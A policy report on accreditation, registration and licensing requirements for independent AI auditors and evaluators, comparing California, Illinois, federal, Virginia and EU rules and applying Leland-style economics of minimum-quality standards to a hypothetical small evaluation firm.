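# Accreditation and minimum-resource requirements for independent AI auditors and evaluators

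## What auditors, evaluators and accreditation are

Accreditation is a formal finding by an authority that an organisation is competent to do a stated kind of audit or test. Laboratories, inspection bodies and certification firms in many industries already work under such a system. Governments are now deciding whether something similar should apply to the organisations that check artificial intelligence (AI) models and the companies that build them. One option is a minimum-resource requirement, a rule that an auditor must have a stated amount of staff, facilities, security, computing or money. Most of the vocabulary comes from product safety and accounting, but writers on AI use some of the words differently. These differences matter when drafting a rule, because its coverage depends on who counts as an "auditor" or a "third party".

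### Auditing and evaluation

An AI auditor is a person or organisation that checks an AI developer's claims, controls or legal compliance on behalf of someone else. An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Many organisations do both.

Suppose a developer publishes a figure for the computing power it used to train a model. An auditor who wants to know whether the figure is true goes to the records: the logs of training runs, the hardware configuration, the declared total set beside the logged one. Nobody has to ask the model anything. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use a training-compute figure as their example of verification, by which they mean confirming that a specific claim is true. (Several of them work for organisations that test AI models, so they have a stake in how the field grows.)

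An evaluator gives a model tasks and scores the results. Evaluators often want both the version the public will get and one with most of the safeguards off, because when a model refuses, they can't tell whether it could have answered. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test models from leading developers before release. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety issues that the developers dealt with before releasing the models.

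Audits and evaluations also produce different results. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, defines an audit as determining how far something fulfils requirements set beforehand, and testing as determining a characteristic by following a procedure. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) point out that a test on its own does not include attestation, a statement that the thing passes. If an evaluator finds that a model completes three out of ten hacking tasks, someone still has to decide whether that is too many.

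Definitions vary. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" for both auditing and evaluation, but only when the work draws on a company's non-public information. They define frontier as no more than about a year behind the best models. A 2025 draft of a California bill, as reproduced by the bill tracker LegiPlex, defined an AI auditor as anyone who "assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party", which covers most evaluators too. Some laws impose duties only on large frontier developers, meaning developers of the most advanced models with revenue above a legal threshold (500 million dollars a year in Illinois).

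### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classify assessments by who does them. First-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides the thing being assessed. For an AI model, this includes testing or auditing by the developer's own staff, or by an outside consultant who acts for the developer and under its control. Second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a bank that tries out a model before buying it. Third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

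Government checks are hard to classify under this scheme. ISO/IEC list regulators that protect consumers among the bodies representing users, which makes their checks second-party. Brundage and colleagues treat the British and American government tests as third-party assessment. If a statute accepts "third-party" results without defining the phrase, it is unclear whether such tests qualify.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An auditor can be independent without being impartial, because a developer that pays it may sway it without having formal authority over it. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took public comments on AI accountability, it recorded warnings that those who pay auditors can "capture" them. Neither quality has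 much to do with skill, since a wholly independent firm may be bad at testing models, and the best testers may work for the company that built the model. Minimum-resource requirements mostly address skill and capacity, so rules meant to ensure independence as well must require it separately.

### From registration to licensing

Authorities can vet auditors more or less strictly. Four arrangements recur, and they run roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

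| Arrangement | What the authority looks at | What follows from not having it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Information the auditor supplies, with little or no test of competence | Absence from an official list, plus whatever penalty a law attaches to that |
| Certification of persons | One individual's knowledge or skill, usually by examination | The individual cannot claim the title |
| Accreditation of organisations | Competence for stated tasks, impartiality, consistent operation | Clients or regulators may decline to rely on the results |
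| Licensing | Fitness to practise | The work is illegal |

California has chosen registration for AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the registration bill as law since September 2026. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version described a public list of auditors and minimum standards of transparency, confidentiality and ethical conduct. An auditor can meet standards like these without being skilled at auditing.

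Certification is a finding by an auditor that a product, a management system or a person meets a standard. The term can be confusing because a developer may hold a certificate for the way it manages AI, and the individual who audits that developer may hold one too. Under the *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* from ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria, candidates for personal certification take online courses, need 70 per cent on the quizzes to qualify for the examination, and then sit a supervised closed-book paper. Passing is good evidence that someone knows the criteria, but weaker evidence that they could find a fault in a new model, which is closer to an evaluator's daily work.

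Accreditation applies to organisations. The current ISO/IEC definition, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, is a third-party attestation of a body's "competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in specific activities. Every accreditation has a scope, the list of tasks for which it is valid. Accreditation for management systems does not show that a firm can test a model for dangerous knowledge of chemistry. Similarly, Carnahan and Phelps note that a standard covering a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element gives no assurance that the pot is safe.

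According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used its 2025 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* to consider certifying or registering individuals, certifying audit processes, and accrediting firms, and chose to begin with individuals. Meanwhile UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. UKAS vets the certifier and the certifier vets how the developer manages AI, but the resulting certificate does not show what any particular model can do.

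Licensing is the strictest of the four because only licensing, by definition, makes unapproved work illegal. An accountants' body told NTIA that AI auditors should be subject to professional licensing, peer review and inspection. ForHumanity uses "licensed" to mean permitted to use its copyrighted criteria for commercial work, so drafters who borrow from the manual should watch for the different meaning.

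Two legal titles do not fit neatly into the table. An independent verification organization (IVO), in California's SB 813, is an AI auditor that the state has designated as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to check products against EU law before sale. Both titles resemble accreditation but also carry a legal function.

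### Who accredits the accreditors

Accreditation bodies follow their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Carnahan and Phelps note that an accreditation body attests its own compliance with this standard, which is a first-party statement in the terms above. That statement has to be backed by peer assessment, in which staff from similar bodies examine the accreditation body's work. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) describes how regional groups of accreditation bodies support these peer evaluations, which feed a worldwide recognition arrangement meant to get accredited results from one country accepted in another. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over this arrangement from two older organisations, the IAF for certification and the ILAC for laboratories.

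The accreditors check one another, so no final authority sits above them. ISO/IEC allow that an accreditor's authority may come from government, contracts or market acceptance. A legislature can write this system into law in one sentence. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) offers regulators a model clause requiring results to come from bodies whose accreditor has signed the arrangement, "for the relevant standard and scope".

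The main drawback of accrediting AI assurance firms is that the underlying technical standards are still limited in number and scope, according to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). Peer assessment can establish that an accreditor runs its business properly, but it cannot supply a standard where nobody has agreed how to test for a given danger. A law that copies the model clause may therefore refer to a scope that no accreditor offers.

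### Kinds of minimum, and three ways to write one

A rule can demand five kinds of resources. The most obvious is staff, measured either as a headcount or as the labour available for each job. Labour is usually counted in person-days, so an audit that occupies four people for ten days takes 40 person-days. DSIT reports that British providers already struggle to find people with the skills, which suggests that a staff minimum would be one of the first requirements they had trouble meeting.

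Facilities might mean a room where auditors can read confidential records without taking copies away. Security covers how well the auditor protects what it learns, and it matters more when the auditor has more access, because a developer's secrets could then be stolen from the auditor too. Computing matters particularly for evaluators. NTIA notes that evaluations need computing power and that the largest companies and some elite universities hold most of it. Funds matter because a firm with no reserves and no insurance could not pay a claim against it. In ForHumanity's scheme, an auditor is liable for false assurances of compliance, and the accreditation service checks that the auditor has a sufficient "financial foundation".

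Any of these can be worded in more than one way. Here is a staffing requirement in three forms.

- "The auditor shall employ at least 20 technical staff." This is an input rule. It counts something the auditor has.
- "The auditor shall have staff who together have the skills needed for the audits it offers." This is a capability criterion: a rule that an auditor must be able to do something, without saying how many people or what equipment it needs.
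- "The auditor shall find at least eight of ten faults that the authority has planted in a test system." This is an outcome test. It looks only at results.

Carnahan and Phelps describe the same choice in engineering, using two standards for a water pipe. One specifies the gauge of copper and the diameter, while the other specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the maker free to use steel. They recommend the second kind where possible, so that standards do not impede innovation. This advice applies only partly to auditors. Pressure-testing a pipe is well understood, but an authority that wants to test auditors by planting realistic faults in an AI system or a developer's records must first work out what realistic faults look like, then keep them secret from the firms being tested.

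A hypothetical firm, Larkfield Evaluations, illustrates how the wordings differ. It has twelve staff, nine of them technical, and four clients. These numbers are only meant to make the later calculations concrete.

Larkfield fails the input rule, and a clerk can quickly confirm this from the payroll. Whether it meets the capability criterion depends on who its nine people are. An assessor would have to interview them and read their past reports, and a second assessor might disagree with the first. Larkfield might also fill a gap by hiring a specialist for one job. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia where a single organisation lacks the expertise, but a rule worded in terms of "staff" may not allow this. Larkfield passes the outcome test if its people find eight faults, even though a firm of sixty that finds six would fail. However, the test covers only the faults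 that somebody thought to plant, and with only ten of them, luck affects the result.

Suppose the regulator adopts the 20-person rule and Larkfield has to close. Whether the public has lost anything depends on how good its nine people were, which the rule doesn't measure. The central question about any minimum is whether it keeps out incompetent auditors, those that are merely small, or both. NTIA warned that credentials that are too strict "could artificially constrain the supply of evaluators", while lower standards might bring in more auditors but make audits less effective. Brundage and colleagues want governments to define minimum requirements for auditors' competence and also want auditing capacity to grow quickly. A minimum headcount could easily do a poor job of ensuring competence and an even worse job of expanding capacity.

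## What current laws and standards require of AI auditors

Neither the main American measures on AI auditors nor the EU's AI Act contains a headcount requirement like the 20-person rule. Lawmakers have instead written capability criteria, such as "sufficient technical expertise" and "demonstrated competence". The figures in their texts are mostly start dates, reporting deadlines and revenue thresholds for developers. Some of the deadlines, which appear outside the clauses on qualifications, still affect how many people an auditor needs.

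### California's register

California's AB 1405 applies whatever the size of the client. It governs "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. Under the version the Legislature passed, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An earlier version would have started in 2027.

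A firm that only measures what a model can do probably falls outside the definition. But if a state law requires a developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, the developer needs that testing for compliance, and a firm that checks the tests is doing a covered audit.

The scheme falls between registration and licensing, since unregistered work is illegal but no official judges an applicant's fitness before it registers. An applicant supplies its contact details, the Californian laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, a self-description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must cite the standards the applicant applies and explain the basis for its claims of accuracy. The agency then publishes the entry with a notice that the state does not endorse anyone listed.

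The staffing rule comes later, among the standards that registered auditors must follow. The people assigned to an audit must "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" to do it competently, including any specialised expertise the subject requires. The test applies to the team, so the size of the firm is irrelevant. If Larkfield sends a lawyer and two engineers to a client, those three must have the necessary knowledge and skills between them, regardless of what the firm's other nine employees know.

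Nobody checks whether an auditor meets the skills clause before the audit. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. A violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General, but the auditor first gets written notice and a chance to correct it. Enforcement of the skills clause therefore depends on someone noticing a bad audit and complaining. The client is often best placed to notice, but may be satisfied with a lenient audit.

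Two independence rules will burden small firms more than large ones. One bars an auditor from assigning people to a client that employed them in the previous twelve months, if their job there carried material responsibility for the subject of the audit. If Larkfield recruits two engineers from one of its four clients, it may have only seven technical staff available for that client for a year, whereas the same restriction would have little effect on a firm of sixty.

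An auditor also may not review its own work, including an assessment it designed or ran for the client. The rule is sensible but awkward for firms that both evaluate and audit. Once a client relies on Larkfield's test results for part of its compliance, a different firm has to audit that part.

AB 1405 sets no minimum for facilities, capital or insurance. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which means protecting clients' confidential material long after the work ends. They also pay an annual fee, which the agency sets at no more than the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The fee could still be high if few auditors register. If the scheme cost $600,000 a year and every auditor paid the same amount, the fee could reach $2,000 with 300 auditors and $20,000 with 30.

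Licensed accountants must also register, but the law deems them to meet its standards on independence, competence and report content if their report covers the required subjects and they follow their profession's own rules. Those rules include the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which requires professional competence and due care, so an accountant who knew nothing about AI could not properly accept the work. But the state's Board of Accountancy, rather than the agency, would investigate a complaint, and the board's experience is in accounting.

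The agency may adopt further professional standards on competence, so California could set a minimum team size or number of person-days by regulation, without a new law.

### California's independent verification organizations

California's SB 813 would have had the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications as safe, for renewable three-year terms. To be designated, an organization would have had to submit a plan covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape. The Attorney General would have set minimum requirements for these plans.

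Certification would have given a developer an affirmative defence if a certified model injured someone, meaning that proof of the certificate could defeat the claim. A later version reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The final text removes the certificates and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

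These changes affect how strict the entry test should be. When a certifier's decision can defeat an injured person's claim, the state has a strong reason to examine the certifier closely, and perhaps to require it to have financial resources. That reason is much weaker when the audit is only one piece of evidence.

By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation as an IVO, the application requirements, and the procedures for suspension. It must consider, at a minimum, how the applicant assesses risk, how it handles conflicts of interest, whether it is independent of the companies it assesses, and whether it is "employing or otherwise engaging personnel with sufficient technical expertise".

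"Otherwise engaging" covers contractors, so Larkfield could bring in a biologist for one assessment without putting her on the payroll. The agency still has to define "sufficient". It could set a number, but the instruction to "consider" is loose enough to let it judge an applicant's staff as a whole instead. The law also requires the agency to align its criteria, where practicable, with existing audit and assurance standards. Established audit firms will probably cite that provision when the agency consults.

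That consultation could determine much of what the criteria require. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, and it may also consult auditors, universities, start-ups and civil society groups. The engineers will help choose the criteria for organisations that may later assess their employers.

The final text sets no minimum for facilities or funds, and it omits the earlier power to charge applicants fees. It mentions security only as a reason to lose the title, since the agency must consider "lapses in cybersecurity", among other matters, when it designs its suspension procedures.

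No developer has to hire an IVO. An auditor that fails to get the title can still register under AB 1405 and work, which limits the harm if the agency makes its requirements too strict. The harm would grow if an insurer, a large customer or another statute began to require designated IVOs, because a standard written for a voluntary title would then determine who could get the work.

### Illinois: compulsory audits without a gatekeeper

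Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's and New York's frontier laws only require developers to describe how they use third parties. The Illinois audits are annual, and the requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first crosses the $500 million threshold, whichever is later.

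Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) divides the auditor's work into an audit of compliance with the Act and an assessment of the developer's internal controls. Neither part requires the auditor to run its own tests on the model, though the auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. A firm could meet the Act's requirements with people who are good at reading safety documents and interviewing managers, provided they know the subject well enough to recognize wrong answers.

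The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The qualification clause sets no numerical minimum.

Read literally, the clause requires the firm to have experience of *employing* experts. A company founded last month by six frontier-safety researchers might therefore fail, because it has almost no history as an employer, while a large consultancy with far less expertise would easily qualify if it had hired two frontier-safety contractors last year. A court would probably accept the founders' own records as demonstrated competence, since employment history is only one part of demonstrating it. A drafter copying the clause could avoid the argument by requiring that the auditor "employs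 or contracts with" such people.

The section creates no licence, register or accreditor. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. If an auditor turns out to be unqualified, the developer that hired it bears the legal risk. In practice, the developer's lawyers therefore decide which auditors are acceptable, and cautious lawyers will probably prefer an established firm to one with twelve people, although the Act does not require this.

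Latham & Watkins expects the requirements to shrink the pool of candidates significantly in the short term. Financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now, and suggests that cybersecurity auditors might build the missing expertise by 2028. The forecast comes from lawyers who advise developers, and it does not include a count of the firms that could qualify.

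The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The financial auditing profession has written down its generally accepted standards, but nobody has done this for frontier AI. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) make this complaint in an opinion column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, and argue that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". They add that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications and made other changes to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

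The Act does not require auditors to have their own facilities. The developer may require them to read confidential material on its premises and may forbid them to copy it or take notes. Working there saves a small auditor the cost of a secure room, but it requires travel and slows the work. Any ban on copying or notes also leaves the auditor with fewer records if anyone later questions its findings.

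Illinois has no capital or insurance requirement for auditors, and developers pay the administrative fees. The auditor's report must list the people who worked on the audit, describe the methods and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If the lists are not redacted, Illinois will soon have a record of how many people frontier audits take, which no legislature has now. A state that wanted a staffing minimum could wait for two or three years of these reports before choosing one.

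### Federal proposals to license auditors

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, Title I would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to retain one. The Center could charge IVOs fees on top of an authorised budget of $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. IAPP's *A View from DC* describes audits twice a year and a liability shield for the auditors. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, which could have displaced the Illinois audit rule before it had been used more than once or twice.

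The draft's authors split it up by committee, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte introduced that bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In mid-September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November.

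The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two kinds of auditor. It would require "large" frontier developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, to have a third party audit their compliance every year. The clause on auditor qualifications nearly repeats the one in Illinois, including the phrase about experience of employing experts. However, it replaces "auditing standards" with "auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", which avoids referring to standards that do not exist. These auditors would not need a licence.

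A "very large" developer has had more than five billion dollars in revenue and at least ten billion in spending over the same period. It would need the yearly audit and also a licensed IVO, which would continually judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance and risk controls were adequate. Judging adequacy is much harder than checking whether a company did what it promised, so it makes sense to vet IVOs more carefully than compliance auditors.

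Under the bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the licensing rules within 180 days of enactment. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, how it would keep them up to date, any subcontractors, and its staff's technical qualifications. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise. The bill does not set a number of staff, but a catch-all clause lets the Under Secretary add other reasonably necessary rules.

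Larkfield could find it harder to show independence from the industry than competence. All its income comes from four clients. If they are all AI developers, an official could reasonably ask whether it can afford to lose one. The bill requires IVOs to report their sources of funding and leaves the limit on financial dependence to be set by regulation.

One ground for revoking an IVO's licence depends on outcomes. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out not to have acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless the IVO shows that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to carry out. This gives large and small auditors the same strong reason to report bad news.

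A careless IVO is hard to detect because catastrophes are rare, and it might go years without a visible failure. The Under Secretary could partly make up for this by ordering extra assessments in which another auditor tries to reproduce an IVO's findings, but this only works if there are at least two capable auditors.

The bill also sets deadlines that in effect require an IVO to have enough staff to meet them. An IVO must deliver an assessment report at least every six months. The developer then has fourteen days to respond, and the IVO has seven days after that to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. If the IVO concludes that new information invalidates an earlier finding, it must issue a supplemental report within seven days. It must report any danger that appears imminent to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

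If all four of Larkfield's clients were very large developers, the firm would owe at least eight reports and eight one-week opinions a year, and would have to keep monitoring four sets of changing models in between. A firm with nine technical staff might manage the scheduled work but fail when two clients had a crisis in the same week. Even without a headcount rule, a regulator reviewing its plan would have good reason to ask how staff would cover for each other.

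Small firms can also take part as subcontractors. An IVO may give parts of an assessment to specialists if it remains fully responsible for the result and the specialists meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality for the part they do. Larkfield could supply the cyber tests for a larger IVO's assessment without organising the whole assessment. The bill leaves open whether a subcontractor would need its own licence, which would decide whether subcontracting is worthwhile for a firm of Larkfield's size.

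The licensing provisions set no minimum for capital or insurance, and another clause removes much of the usual reason for one. It would make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over harm from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Small firms could enter the market without buying insurance that might be impossible to get. But people whom a merely negligent auditor had failed to protect could recover nothing from it, and the threat of losing the licence would have to deter negligence, as liability does elsewhere.

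The bill would require very large developers to retain an IVO starting one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to accept a client. If no IVO qualifies, the duty would never begin. But one licensed firm with room for a single client would start the one-year period for every very large developer, so drafters who borrow the idea might prefer to base the start date on how many clients licensed IVOs can accept. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity to meet demand and the barriers to entry.

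### Virginia's study

Virginia has decided to study the question before legislating. An act of its General Assembly directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for IVOs that would check AI models and applications against best practices for preventing injury and property damage. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also consider a licensing scheme and which state agency could run it. Its report is due on 1 November 2026.

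The act lists topics for the study, including how to measure risk, what other states do and what a framework would cost the state. It does not list the supply of competent auditors or the cost to auditors. The commission could cover both under licensing feasibility, which would be hard to judge without them.

### Notified bodies and the standard for certifiers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed requirements on an auditor's resources, but they too include no numbers. Article 31 requires a notified body to have "permanent availability of sufficient administrative, technical, legal and scientific personnel" with experience of the relevant AI systems. The body must also have enough competence of its own to evaluate work that outsiders do for it. A firm could therefore use contractors for much of the testing, but it could not consist only of a manager who hires outside experts,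 which the phrase "otherwise engaging" in California's SB 813 might allow.

The Act also requires "suitable cybersecurity" and "appropriate liability insurance". Insurance is not required where the member state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. "Appropriate" leaves the amount to judgement, so two national authorities could accept very different policies for the same risk.

Each member state has a notifying authority that decides who qualifies as a notified body. Applicants submit an accreditation certificate if they have one and other documentary evidence if they do not, so accreditation helps but is not compulsory. Providers may assess most high-risk AI systems themselves. They need a notified body mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already require an outside check. General-purpose models come under different provisions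 and a voluntary code of practice.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, including what a certifier's personnel must know about AI and how much auditor time it must allow for a client. The general standard already requires certifiers to have adequate arrangements, such as insurance or reserves, to cover their liabilities.

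Audit time is the closest these instruments come to a numerical minimum for resources, but it is set for each audit rather than for the firm. If a client needs 40 person-days, a small certifier such as Larkfield can supply them just as a sixty-person firm can, and it can comply by taking fewer clients. Audit time is a poor measure of quality, though, because a certifier can spend 40 person-days reading policies and learn nothing about whether the company follows them.

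The table lists the requirements by instrument. In the last column, "Criterion" means that the instrument sets a capability criterion but gives no figure for staff, facilities or funds.

| Instrument | When it applies | Staff | Facilities, security and money | Number or criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB 1405, California | Covered audits from 1 January 2029 | Assigned team must "collectively possess" the skills; accountants follow their profession's rules | Ten years of records; annual fee capped at the scheme's cost | Criterion |
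| SB 813, California | Optional title; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | "Sufficient technical expertise", from employees or contractors | Cybersecurity lapses count towards suspension | Criterion, for the agency to define |
| SB 315, Illinois | Yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | "Demonstrated competence", with experience of employing or contracting experts | Developer's security rules; no financial interest either way | Criterion |
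| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Large frontier developers, one year after enactment | Almost the same as Illinois | Almost the same as Illinois | Criterion |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO licence (bill) | Very large developers, one year after the first licence to an IVO with capacity | Adequate plan, including personnel's technical qualifications | Confidentiality rules; immunity from most lawsuits | Criterion, plus reporting deadlines |
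| Virginia study | Report due 1 November 2026 | None yet | None yet | Neither |
| AI Act, Article 31 | Notified bodies | Permanent availability of "sufficient" personnel | "Suitable cybersecurity"; "appropriate" insurance | Criterion |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Knowledge of AI; audit time for each client | Insurance or reserves, under the general standard | Criterion for competence; time rule for each job |

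## When a minimum requirement is justified

Every minimum keeps some auditors out of the market, including some who would have done good work. A legislature that sets one assumes that clients would otherwise choose badly, or that nobody would offer them a good audit. Since the 1970s, economists have studied whether such assumptions hold, mostly for licensed occupations.

### When buyers cannot see quality

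The standard case for a minimum comes from *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), by the economist Hayne Leland. It builds on George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars leave the market rather than sell at that price, which lowers the average, so buyers offer less and the next-best sellers leave too. Leland showed that quality deteriorates this way in markets generally when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. AI auditing seems a likely case, because a client that receives a clean report often can't tell whether nothing was wrong or the auditor didn't know where to look.

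A simplified example shows how a minimum can help. Suppose the quality of AI auditors, q, is spread evenly from 0 (useless) to 1 (excellent). An audit costs the auditor $100,000 × q and is worth $150,000 × q to the client. An auditor with a quality of 0.6 therefore spends $60,000 on an audit worth $90,000. The $30,000 difference is the surplus, and the price determines how the auditor and client divide it.

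Clients who can't see an auditor's quality, q, start by offering $75,000, which is what an average audit is worth. Auditors with q above 0.75 would lose money at that price, so they withdraw. The remaining auditors have an average q of 0.375, and their audits are worth about $56,000 on average. Clients cut their offer to that amount, and auditors with q above 0.56 withdraw. The price falls by a quarter in each round until nobody trades, even though every audit was worth more than it cost.

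Suppose an authority bars every auditor whose quality is below a floor, f. If everyone else stays, their average quality is (1 + f)/2, so an average audit is worth $75,000 × (1 + f). The best auditors stay only if that covers their cost of $100,000, which requires a floor of at least one third. The surplus, averaged over all auditors including those barred, is then $25,000 × (1 − f²). It is about $22,200 at a floor of one third and shrinks as the floor rises, because each increase removes auditors whose work was worth buying.

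| Floor | Qualities that trade | Price of an audit | Average surplus | Profit of an auditor with quality 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | No trade | $0 | $0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | $60,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| One third | One third to 1 | $100,000 | $22,200 | $10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | $112,500 | $18,750 | $22,500 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | $135,000 | $9,000 | $45,000 |

The prices assume that clients outnumber auditors and bid up to what an average audit is worth.

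If clients could see quality, every auditor would find clients and the surplus would be $25,000, which is more than even the best minimum achieves. Leland similarly concluded that a minimum raises welfare in a number of cases but usually isn't the ideal remedy. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, he acknowledged that certification, which informs buyers without barring anyone, would probably do better even where licensing helps. The blog lists a low cost of providing quality among the conditions that favour a minimum. AI auditing doesn't seem to meet this condition, because frontier-safety researchers are scarce and developers want to hire them too.

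Leland also argued that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, and the last column of the table shows why. An auditor with a quality of 0.9 earns the most under the strictest floor, where total surplus is only about 40 per cent of its highest value. Such a firm's advice on where to set the floor would be suspect even if the firm sincerely believed in high standards.

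The minimum in the example applies to quality itself, which a statute can't measure directly. A headcount rule helps only to the extent that larger auditors tend to be better. If size and quality are unrelated, a 20-person minimum removes good and bad auditors in equal proportion, average quality stays the same, and the market collapses as before.

A minimum requirement that is only partly linked to quality helps less than one might expect. Suppose a headcount rule removes nine in ten of the auditors with quality below one third, but also three in ten of those above it because they are small. The remaining audits are worth $95,000 on average, so the best auditors can't cover their costs and begin to leave. The market settles at a price of about $77,000 and a surplus of about $8,800, slightly less than under the floor of 0.8. A large firm with a quality of 0.9 would pass the headcount rule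 but still withdraw, because its audits cost $90,000.

These results depend on good auditors having higher costs than bad ones. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger found that when suppliers' opportunity costs instead fall as quality rises, the market need not undersupply quality and licensing is not always desirable. Leland's assumption seems closer to the truth for AI, since the people best able to test a model can usually earn a lot by building one. Still, as Metzger warned, buyers' inability to see quality is not enough by itself to justify a minimum.

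### When the buyer would accept a bad audit

Buyers in Leland's model want quality but can't identify it, whereas a developer that the law forces to buy an audit may just want a cheap pass. If a clean report is worth $50,000 to the developer however good the auditor is, it would hire the cheapest auditor the law allows, even if it could see every auditor's quality perfectly. Publishing information about auditors would not change its choice, but a minimum quality requirement would lead it to buy audits of exactly that quality.

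If audits were voluntary, this developer would skip the audit if the floor rose above 0.5, because it would then cost more than $50,000. A legal duty to be audited removes that limit on the floor. Compulsory schemes such as Illinois's therefore have a better reason for a minimum than voluntary ones, but the choice of what the minimum measures also matters more. Auditors competing for clients who only want a pass will meet the rule as cheaply as they can, and some would satisfy a 20-person rule by hiring twenty inexpensive people.

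When an AI developer hires a doubtful auditor at a discount, the people harmed by a danger the auditor missed don't share in the discount. This weakens an objection to standards from Jonathan Berk, a finance professor. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes research in which he and a co-author found that consumers can be better off without standards, even if some of them hire charlatans. Berk argues that prices already reflect the risk of hiring a charlatan, and that standards that force charlatans out reduce competition and raise prices. His argument makes sense for a homeowner who hires a doubtful plumber at a discount, because the homeowner also bears the risk.

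### Training as a required investment

Carl Shapiro's *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (1986) treats a licence as a rule that professionals must invest a minimum amount in their own training. It focuses on moral hazard, the temptation to skimp on work that the client can't check. Training reduces this problem, presumably because it makes careful work easier.

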